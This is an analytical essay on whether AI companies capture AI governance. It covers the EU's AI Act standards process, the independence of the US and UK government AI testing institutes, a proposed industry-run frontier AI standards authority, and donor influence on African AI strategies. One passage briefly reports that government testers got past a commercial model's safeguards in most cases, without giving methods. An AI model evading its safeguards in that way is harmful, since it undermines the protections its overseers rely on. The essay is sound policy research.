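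The Commission conceded almost nothing on disclosure. Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would shut out AI providers, whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against disclosing them, since publishing a list of employers would exclude nobody. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This is plausible for drafts, which resemble the documents that national bodies sell, but not for a list of members' employers, which they don't sell.

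Anjinho was not satisfied either. In a letter of 30 April, published in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she wrote that the Court had ruled on public access to finished standards but not on whether the public interest also required access to minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had any legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

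The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that it conducts a meaningful review of the substance of standards before approving them. She also noted its work to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. When the Ombudsman announced the result two days later, the headline was about the request for transparency rather than the finding of no maladministration.

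The decision is good news for the Commission, but it does not settle whether companies have captured Europe's AI standards. Anjinho judged whether an EU institution had supervised a process properly, and the quality of that supervision does not show whether companies dominate the process. Her suggestions are not binding, so the employers of the people who write the standards may well stay secret.

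### Did the companies get the text they wanted?

To show capture, one has to show that companies affected the standards themselves. The best evidence on whether they did comes from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart, SC 42, told Corporate Europe Observatory that American interests and large technology companies had pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item.

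The trouble was that, as the European Commission explained, ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects disabled applicants. A manager concerned with risk to the organisation could compare the likely cost of complaints and lawsuits with the savings from the software. A manager who follows the Act has to consider how the rejections affect the applicants, even if none of them sues.

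The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because of this difference and because the two management systems had different aims. JTC 21 then went through the international text line by line, kept what fitted the Act and replaced what didn't. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on the draft on 14 October 2025. That draft became EN 18286.

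The large companies lost the best-documented dispute over content, which is evidence against capture and supports Anjinho's view that the Commission's review has some force. But it doesn't rule out influence at an earlier stage. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a third of the standards in progress at JTC 21 closely resembled ISO and IEC standards. Seven of the international standards had a named editor, and six of those editors represented companies. The expert who described the fight also said that lobbying by technology companies had often kept international AI standards as recommendations, because requirements cost industry a lot of money.

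If companies have captured Europe's AI standards, they may have had more success in SC 42 than in JTC 21, but the evidence for this comes largely from one anonymous expert. The definition of risk is a poor example of their influence, since ISO and the IEC expect all their standards to use it. AI companies may have found it convenient without having helped write it.

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the European drafts against a checklist. It asks, among other things, whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce its tests. The officials found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. If the drafts were too vague, that would have suited companies that wanted an easy standard, but it would also be a natural result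 of asking a committee to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements for the first time. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to know who proposed the vague wording and who objected to it.

### Late standards and a shortcut

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. By November 2025 the group working on risk management was still dealing with requests to reconsider individual clauses, and ETUC expected working drafts on datasets and bias in December at the earliest. At a plenary meeting that month the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

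The fight over ISO/IEC 42001 caused part of the delay by holding up work on quality management for more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that big technology companies were stalling on purpose to keep the work at the international level. They may be right, but nobody has published evidence of it, and a committee with a new subject and many part-time experts could easily be late without deliberate stalling.

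In October 2025, to speed up the work, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if national bodies approved it at the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measures exceptional and temporary, and stresses that the working groups will still see each draft and send final comments before the enquiry.

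Some experts in the working groups objected, and the committee's chair drew up a plan to take their concerns into account. The experts had reason to worry, because when a standard skips the formal vote, the drafters deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version. A consumer group could therefore convince everyone that a draft had a serious flaw and still see it published with that flaw. Yet the Commission later named the public enquiry as one way outsiders can influence a standard. EN 18286, at least, went through a formal vote.

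It's unclear whether the shortcut favours large companies. A small drafting group makes it less useful to have employees in seven delegations. But it also means the text is written by people who were "already active", and large companies can most easily pay people to be active.

As a fallback, Article 41 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission write common specifications in several situations, such as when the standards bodies miss their deadline or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. Companies that follow common specifications receive the same presumption of conformity as they would from a harmonised standard. This power could discourage stalling if companies believe the Commission would use it, because a company that held up the committee would risk getting rules it had no part in drafting. But in February 2026 the Commission wrote that it was not planning any common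 specifications at that stage and might fill the gaps with guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

The delay in the standards has also affected the law. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that on 19 November 2025 the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to reduce administrative burdens on business. The Commission proposed to link those duties to the availability of standards and other support. They would start by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. EN 18286 gained its legal effect in October 2026, and CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the other key standards by the end of 2026. Companies that wanted more time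 benefited from the delay, whether or not they caused it.

### Applying the capture test

The first part of Carpenter and Moss's test concerns the public interest, which is easier to state here than in most disputes over standards. This part is met because the AI Act says that high-risk systems should not endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and a critic can dispute whether a particular clause serves that aim.

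It has not been shown that Europe's AI standards favour industry over the public interest. EN 18286 moved away from the text that large companies reportedly wanted, and the Commission accepted it. But it is only a process standard. The standards on bias, datasets and risk management will be a harder test of the standards bodies' independence, because strict requirements there could force companies to change what they sell.

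The interviews provide some evidence of intent, since they suggest that large companies wanted lighter rules and tried to keep Europe close to the international standards. But a company that sells in fifty countries may also want a single standard simply to save money. That motive alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires an intention to move the rule away from the public interest.

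Whether companies caused particular changes to the standards is the hardest part to judge, because the public can't see who proposed each change. On the present evidence, companies have a great deal of influence over how Europe's AI standards are made, but nobody has shown that they have captured the standards themselves.

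## Are government AI institutes and company-run bodies independent?

A president or minister who dislikes a government AI institute's work can replace its director or halt a report within days, whereas a company that wants to change a European standard has to persuade working groups and national committees, which can take years. AI companies could set up a body that no minister controls, but it would depend on the firms whose models it judged. The table compares a US institute, a British one and an authority that three AI companies hope to launch.

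| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Taxes, $10 million a year | Taxes, about $80 million a year, plus company contributions to a research fund | Probably the AI companies |
| Appointments | The administration; no permanent director since July 2026 | The government | So far, a working group set up by the companies |
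| Freedom to publish | Has stopped publishing its research | Publishes, though not always with the names of the models | No known rule |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, at least at first |

### The US centre and the White House

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration reorganised and renamed it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November 2026, put its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Its funding has not risen since 2024/25, although the models it tests are now far more capable. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This may be public-spirited, but a company might also prefer one well-funded federal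 tester to many state regulators.

Its leadership has been less stable than its budget. In April 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director and then replaced him within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a department official said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. But MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

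If the Post is right, the White House objected to one particular company, which looks more like politics than concern for the centre's independence. A ban on hiring from any AI company could be a sensible protection against industry influence, but it would also have excluded Burns for his time at OpenAI, and the department could have applied it before choosing him.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and nobody publicly gave a reason. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people believed the centre had lost influence in a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI policy. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the centre's acting director since Fall resigned.

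The centre used to publish its findings. In November 2024 it and the British institute released a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases. It later published tests of Chinese models, including how they answered political questions. By June 2026 the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August Congress began asking about the lack of reports, and the centre still wasn't publishing in November.

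A test result can be worth keeping secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer network would also help attackers. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect tests of advanced models to produce findings that are valuable to national security. (Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI advisor at NIST.) They propose publishing an unclassified rating, giving the developer confidential findings and classifying the dangerous details. The centre could therefore keep methods of attack secret and still publish some of its results.

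The administration has also kept its testing rules from the public. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. National security might justify withholding parts of the framework, but it seems a weaker reason for withholding which models the framework covers or who decides whether a company has followed it.

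The newest concern is who directs the centre's staff. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that being closer to President Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

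The reply is partly right, because a tiny office that nobody listens to can't do much good, but it concerns the centre's influence rather than its independence. An informal arrangement also leaves fewer records than a formal one, so a later inquiry might not find out who asked for a report to be changed. And as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't compare its findings with what officials say about them.

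The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate federal AI policy and engagement with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

### What a law would change

Congress has considered giving the centre a basis in law, which would make it harder for a president to abolish it by reorganising a department. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill to do this on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

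The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He also proposed lifting a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew that proposal too.

After the committee vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Obernolte was also leading a bipartisan draft that would combine the measure with a provision overriding many state AI laws. That provision could draw opposition that a bill on the centre alone would not.

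The bill would do more to keep the centre open than to make it independent. The provisions Roll Call describes deal with its name, budget and staffing. A president could still dismiss the director over an unwelcome finding or order the centre not to publish it, unless the final law also restricted dismissals or required publication.

### The British institute's other dependence

The British institute has a much larger budget than the US centre, roughly $80 million a year if $10 million is about one-eighth of it. It can therefore afford specialists and computing time that the US centre would struggle to pay for, and no AI company can threaten its ability to pay staff.

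Companies contribute to some of the AI research that the British government organises. In July 2025 the government announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems under control, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers. OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million that the fund had reached by February 2026.

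OpenAI's contributions to the fund create less dependence than paying the institute's testers would, because the fund supports researchers elsewhere. If OpenAI stopped contributing, some projects might lose money, but the institute could still test OpenAI's models. The contributions could still affect which topics are studied, because they are for alignment research. A company might gladly support a study of how to make future systems obedient but be much less interested in a study of whether its present chatbot harms teenagers.

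Companies' control over access to their models gives them a stronger hold over the institute. According to Nguyen and colleagues, outside evaluators generally get access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Suppose the institute publishes an embarrassing report about a company's model in March, and the company plans to release a new one in June. The company could provide the new model four days before release instead of four weeks, leaving time for only the simplest tests. Doing so might cause bad publicity but would break no rule. The institute therefore has a reason to word its March report carefully, even if nobody asks it to.

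Nobody has shown that the institute softened a report for this reason. But it has not always named the companies whose models it tested. In May 2024 it released test results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers could not tell which company had done badly. Six months later, the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet named both the model and its maker.

The institute has also chosen not to impose requirements, and the government said at the launch that the institute would not determine regulation either. This probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and there is less reason to capture a body that can't block a product. But it also means that someone else has to act when the institute finds a problem, because a company can still release a model after a worrying report.

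Ministers can influence the institute more directly than companies can. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers may have had good reasons to concentrate a limited staff on weapons and cyberattacks, but a government can narrow an institute's work this way without changing any test results. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. A government that hopes to buy from AI companies and attract their investment may not want its institute to be too hard on them.

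### A standards authority run by AI companies

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI began as a proposal for a more public body. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need to hire excellent engineers and pay for large amounts of computing.

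Under his plan, the body would decide which models count as "frontier" by setting thresholds on benchmarks. At first, companies would voluntarily share those models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. The body would start with tests developed in consultation with the companies and later build its own secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger seemed serious enough.

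The idea moved quickly at first. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he had received very positive signals from the administration and wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. Within days, as Kahn recounts, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would oversee the new body.

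Federal oversight then dropped out of the plan. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller account in Chinese by 李, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The three companies had reportedly wanted federal oversight, so it would be unfair to describe the authority as a plan to escape it.

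The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the collaboration on 15 September. The working group's plans were still tentative later that month, and it had not yet approached everyone it was considering. Candidates for senior posts included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. One possible scientific adviser was Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's centre. He may be an excellent technical choice, but with both roles he would not look independent of either the companies or the government.

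The authority's founders also had not decided whether it should test models itself. Some members of the working group thought the US centre lacked the resources to run the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and wanted to supplement the centre's existing tests. Companies can therefore cite the centre's small budget as a reason to have their own tester.

Membership may be even more contentious. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would itself write the benchmarks that decide this, so its founders could set the threshold high enough to exempt a cheap product of their own or low enough to burden a smaller rival. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American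 developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Hydrolevel's experience shows why a small competitor might worry.

### What federal supervision adds to FINRA

FINRA, the model for the authority, is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them and watches the markets for manipulation. The industry therefore pays for its own regulation, but Congress and the SEC control the terms.

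US law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to join FINRA. A broker who dislikes a rule can't stop paying FINRA without giving up most of the business. FINRA must normally submit new rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules, inspect its work, hear appeals from brokers it has punished and remove its officials for serious failures. FINRA's board must have more governors from outside the industry than from inside it.

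FINRA still has many critics. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring brokerage firms over investors. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA did not use its power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" in the first year, although at least 13 firms seemed to deserve the label. SLCG works for firms involved in securities litigation, so it is not neutral, but that does not easily explain a count of zero.

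Nguyen and colleagues are doubtful about the board rule too. They warn of "composition drift", in which the outside governors develop their own conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from the public's priorities. They compare companies that pay for their own evaluation to banks that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. SEC supervision gives someone outside the industry the power to correct these problems, though it doesn't remove them.

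The main problem for an AI authority without such supervision would be that its members could leave. Suppose three companies each pay the authority $50 million a year, and it proposes a test that would delay one company's new model by two months and cost that company $500 million in sales. By leaving, the company would avoid both the lost sales and the annual fee, while the authority would lose a third of its budget and any right to test the model. The other two companies would then face a rival that doesn't have to wait. Knowing this, the authority might never propose the test. If the law made membership a condition of selling in the United States, leaving would cost the company far more than the delay.

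Nobody outside the industry would have to approve the authority's rules, either. The SEC can reject a FINRA rule that protects large brokers from small ones. If the AI authority wrote a rule that protected large AI companies from small ones, a company like Cohere would have to complain to the authority itself or bring a lawsuit that could take years, as Hydrolevel and Carlon did.

Antitrust law could also limit what a purely private authority does for safety. Courts have exempted some conduct from antitrust law because the SEC supervises it, but a private agreement among competitors has no such protection. Hassabis would like his body to be able to coordinate a slowdown in development. A court might see such an agreement among three rivals as an agreement to restrict supply, even if it was good for public safety. Without government oversight, the authority could therefore be too weak on safety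 as well as too friendly to its founders.

The authority could be useful even while voluntary. Common rules for reporting incidents would let outsiders compare companies, and a shared list of qualified auditors would make it harder for a company to choose an incompetent one. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a clear plan for making the system mandatory. Hassabis's original proposal included a way to make the rules mandatory, but the authority has no power to do that without the government.

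### Protection from companies, exposure to politicians

Tax funding protects a standards body from companies that might threaten to stop paying, but it lets the government of the day make the same threat. In the US centre's case, no company cut its budget or took away its right to publish, but the administration removed one director and reportedly stopped its reports. A larger budget from the same source would let the centre run more tests but would not make it freer to release the results.

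Tax funding may not fully protect the centre from company influence, either. An AI company that has influence with the president doesn't need to sway the centre's staff itself, because it can ask the White House to do so. The critics who fear that officials might mute findings in deference to the industry are worried about both political and corporate influence.

One advantage a company-funded body would have over a government institute is that no minister could dismiss its director for publishing a test that showed a government's favourite model was dangerous. That freedom would matter most when the government has a stake in the result, as in a test of how chatbots describe the president's record before an election. It would help much less in deciding whether a profitable model should wait another two months for safety checks, because the companies have a stake in that decision.

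Of the three bodies, the British institute currently has the best claim to independence, because it has a substantial public budget and still publishes. But it depends on companies for models and on ministers for almost everything else, and its good record so far is partly due to their restraint.

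## What happens when donors or foreign companies pay for a country's AI rules?

Few governments could pay for an institute like Britain's, and some would struggle to keep even one specialist working on AI standards. According to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), few countries have people with the skills to evaluate the most advanced AI models or to play a real role in governing them, and even many rich countries fall short. Foreign companies, foundations and aid agencies have offered to help, but some sell the products the rules will cover, and others have firm views on what the rules should be.

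### Who can afford to take part

A country that wants a say in SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, has to join it and then find people to read the drafts. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members, which vote, and 16 observers, together less than a quarter of the 193 UN member states. SC 42 had published six standards by then. ISO now lists 59 of the committee's standards as contributing to the UN's development goals, so a new delegation has far more to catch up on. More countries may have joined since 2020, but membership counts don't distinguish countries that send experts from those that only vote.

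The American national body, ANSI, runs SC 42's secretariat. Twenty-nine organisations can contribute to the committee's work without a vote, and at least eight of them are European, including the European Parliament. None is a regional organisation for Africa, Asia or Latin America, although worldwide bodies such as UNESCO and Consumers International may represent some people in those regions.

Civil society groups have similar trouble paying for staff and travel. In a survey for *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, by the worldwide civil society alliance CIVICUS, only 17% of responding groups tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated, while about a third said they would like to. A Ugandan group said it could not afford to attend important meetings. Others mentioned strict visa rules, the dominance of English and the price of mobile data for online meetings.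 The survey asked about AI policy in general. Taking part in standards committees is probably harder still, because the work is more technical and takes years.

### Nigeria's strategy and its helpers

The best-documented outside help has gone to national AI strategies. A strategy sets out what a government hopes to do, such as training workers or building data centres. A standard contains requirements that a company or product can fail to meet. A government can use its strategy to tell its standards body what to work on, but a company that helped with the strategy may have had no part in the standards. The published criticism of donor influence in Africa is about strategies and laws. It is still unclear who pays for the AI work of African national standards bodies and whether those funders have influenced any standard.

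Nigeria launched its AI strategy in April 2025. The work began with a four-day workshop in April 2024, and public feedback and expert reviews continued until January 2025, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of AI policies. Just Security's *Africa’s AI Strategies Cannot Say No* reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google helped create the workshop, and that Google separately committed $2.1 million to support the strategy's implementation. The Pan-African Review's *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa’s AI Moment* states that the three companies supported the drafting itself.

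Both are opinion articles. The Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy particularly thanks Lagos Business School, Data Science Nigeria and three state bodies in the August 2024 draft of its *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. It doesn't single out any foreign company, though it also thanks unnamed "other stakeholders". This doesn't contradict the two articles, since a company can help to run a workshop without writing any of the text, but it leaves the companies' share in the drafting unclear.

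The evidence of influence on the content is stronger. According to passages quoted by Just Security, the final strategy is "consistent with" and "guided" by *AI Sprinters*, a Google report. In it, Google recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", meaning that public offices should rent computing from cloud companies by default instead of running their own servers. Google sells cloud services, so it would gain if Nigeria followed this advice.

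Still, Nigerian officials may have found Google's report useful on its merits. Renting computing capacity could suit a ministry with unreliable electricity, whoever recommends it. To show that Google changed the strategy, someone would have to find a passage that the ministry would not have written without Google's help. Comparing the 2024 draft with the final version would not be enough, because the workshop came before the draft, so both versions could already contain the companies' ideas.

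Companies have also supported Nigerian organisations that work on AI policy. Google's charitable arm gave Data Science Nigeria ₦2.8 billion for AI skills training, according to OECD's *AI Talent Development* (2025). The ministry thanked Data Science Nigeria, among others, for helping with the strategy. A government list of AI projects, NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026), credits Data Science Nigeria and Microsoft with training the Nigeria Data Protection Commission in AI governance.

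The training for the commission raises a more direct conflict of interest than the skills grant, because Nigeria's data protection law applies to foreign companies such as Microsoft. The commission may badly need the training, and nothing suggests that the training has made it more lenient. But a company that helps train its regulator can influence what the regulator's staff consider normal handling of data.

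### Rwanda, Zimbabwe and the African Union

Rwanda and Zimbabwe, like Nigeria, had outside help. Rwanda developed its AI policy with GIZ, the German development agency, and the World Economic Forum, according to Just Security. Zimbabwe launched its strategy in March 2026 after UNESCO gave it technical assistance paid for by a US foundation. In the strategy, the government promises "computational sovereignty" but sets out no budget. This could give donors influence even if they had none over the text, because the parts of an unfunded plan that go ahead are likely to be the ones somebody offers to pay for.

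TechTrends' *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates* describes an agreement between Google and the African Union Commission, which runs the union's daily business. It reports that Google will help train public officials in AI and give teachers access to its Gemini models. The agreement also refers to work on climate resilience. The African Union endorsed its continental AI strategy in July 2024, and TechTrends reported on the partnership in 2026, so the partnership is unlikely to have shaped the strategy.

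TechTrends is more concerned about the rules that African officials have yet to write. Civil servants decide what a government's AI suppliers must offer. Procurement cycles often last three to five years, and renewal terms tend to favour the existing supplier. An official who learned about AI on Google's tools might unintentionally favour Google by writing requirements that the company already meets. TechTrends accepts that the training could instead produce officials who can question suppliers about their models and liability. It documents an agreement on training and access, but its concern about the rules is a prediction.

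### Can a government refuse its donors?

Just Security argues that African governments cannot turn a partner down because they have organised their strategies around "development". A regulator would normally treat a company it is about to regulate as an interested party, but Nigeria's strategy lists Google, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia as "Platform Enablers" and "Support Systems". The African Union's strategy has a category of "Development Partners" that places foreign technology companies alongside African governments. Treating a company as a partner in development makes its money look like aid and its conflict of interest easier to overlook.

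The word "development" also gives officials no way to choose between offers, because they can use it to justify both inviting foreign companies in and keeping them out. Just Security's main example is the treatment of workers. Kenyans employed by the contractor Sama labelled traumatic material for OpenAI for as little as $1.32 an hour, yet the African Union's strategy does not mention data labellers' working conditions. Just Security recommends replacing general talk of development with specific duties, such as the same minimum wage for outsourced AI workers as for people in equivalent local jobs.

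This criticism of the wording is persuasive, but it doesn't show that donors caused the wording. Governments that pay for their own strategies also use broad phrases that commit them to very little. Governments also usually refuse companies through laws and contracts rather than strategies. Nigeria already has a data protection law that it can enforce against foreign companies, whatever the strategy says about them.

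Foreign governments can also put pressure on a country whose rules they haven't paid for. South Africa has been trying to reform its copyright law since 2015, partly to give people with visual impairments better access to books. American copyright owners feared that the bill would weaken their protection. Just Security recounts that the US Trade Representative threatened to withdraw $2.38 billion in trade benefits over the bill's fair-use provisions, even though South Africa had modelled them on American law.

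Brazil offers a clearer example of companies changing an AI rule. The Pan-African Review reports that OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google lobbied the Brazilian government in 2025, and that the government then removed content recommendation algorithms from the high-risk category in its AI bill. If that account is right, the companies changed the bill through lobbying rather than funding. But according to CIVICUS, civil society groups had earlier successfully opposed a weaker draft that industry favoured.

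The most obvious reply to Just Security is that a government without donors might have no expertise at all. Independence is of little use to a regulator whose staff can't understand a company's technical documents. Even The Pan-African Review, which warns against corporate influence, accepts that foreign partnerships and funding can help fill gaps. It also points out that the recent instability of USAID, the American aid agency, showed the danger of relying too heavily on outside money. A donor's departure can do damage even if the donor never tried to influence anything.

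Donors also affect which experts a country has. Disha Verma, who works on AI policy in India for the Tech Global Institute, told CIVICUS that funders readily support people who want to build a safety institute or work with an AI provider on guardrails. Researchers who argue that the police or welfare offices should not use AI at all get no funding, she said. This is one person's account, but if it is typical, a country could have many experts on making AI systems safer but very few with funding to ask whether the government should buy them.

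Another reply is that a government with several donors can play them off against one another and may get a better offer. African governments do have a choice of partners. Ghana has worked with G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Morocco with the French company Mistral, while OpenAI and the Gates Foundation are putting $50 million into AI for health care in Rwanda.

But this works only if the donors want different things. Suppose four donors each pay a quarter of a national AI office's budget, and the office proposes that companies store citizens' data inside the country. If one donor objects and leaves, the office loses a quarter of its money and can probably carry on. If three of the four are cloud companies with the same objection, it could lose three-quarters. TechTrends therefore puts more hope in African governments negotiating together, because a company can get its way more easily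 when it deals with each government separately.

### An American agency and a think tank

Agencies in rich countries also look for outside help. NIST, the US standards agency, was short of money when it took on the new US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and it planned to give research grants to outside groups. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House science committee, three from each party, sent NIST's director a letter about the institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). One of them, Jay Obernolte, later sponsored the bill to give the institute's successor a legal basis.

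The lawmakers criticised NIST for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competition for the grants, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. They also complained about the quality and secrecy of AI safety research by outside groups. They did not name the intended recipients, but the article identified one as the RAND Corporation, which it described as a think tank with ties to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is strongly interested in the dangers of AI.

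The identification comes from two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, according to technoartistsnews' repost of the article (2023). In a footnote, the lawmakers also cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of research that failed peer review. RAND's spokeswoman, Erin Dick, said the committee had misrepresented the think tank. NIST's spokesperson said only that the agency would respond through the appropriate channels, according to a WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom. Five days after the letter, NIST publicly asked for advice on standards for testing AI models, though it was unclear whether the letter had prompted this.

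In this case NIST planned to pay RAND, so a philanthropist could have influenced NIST only indirectly, by funding research at RAND that NIST then relied on. That is possible, and an open competition would have let other researchers challenge RAND's approach. But the institute was only weeks old, and the lawmakers complained about how NIST chose its partners and the quality of those partners' research. Their complaint is not evidence that RAND or its donors changed a standard.

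### The UN's scientific panel

Countries that can't afford their own experts could rely less on companies if they had a trustworthy international source of advice. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, partly to give all governments access to the same evidence. Its 40 members assess research on AI but do not set standards. The panel needs donors too, and its preliminary report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy created with the fortune of eBay's founder.

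The list is not detailed enough for Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, who point out that it gives no amounts or conditions. The report also contains no declarations of the members' own interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. (Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed that it has received money from the Omidyar Network as well.)

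Some interests of the members of the UN's AI panel are public. Four of the 40 have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two members who work for companies, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Ties to governments can also create conflicts of interest. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee because of his reported links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank.

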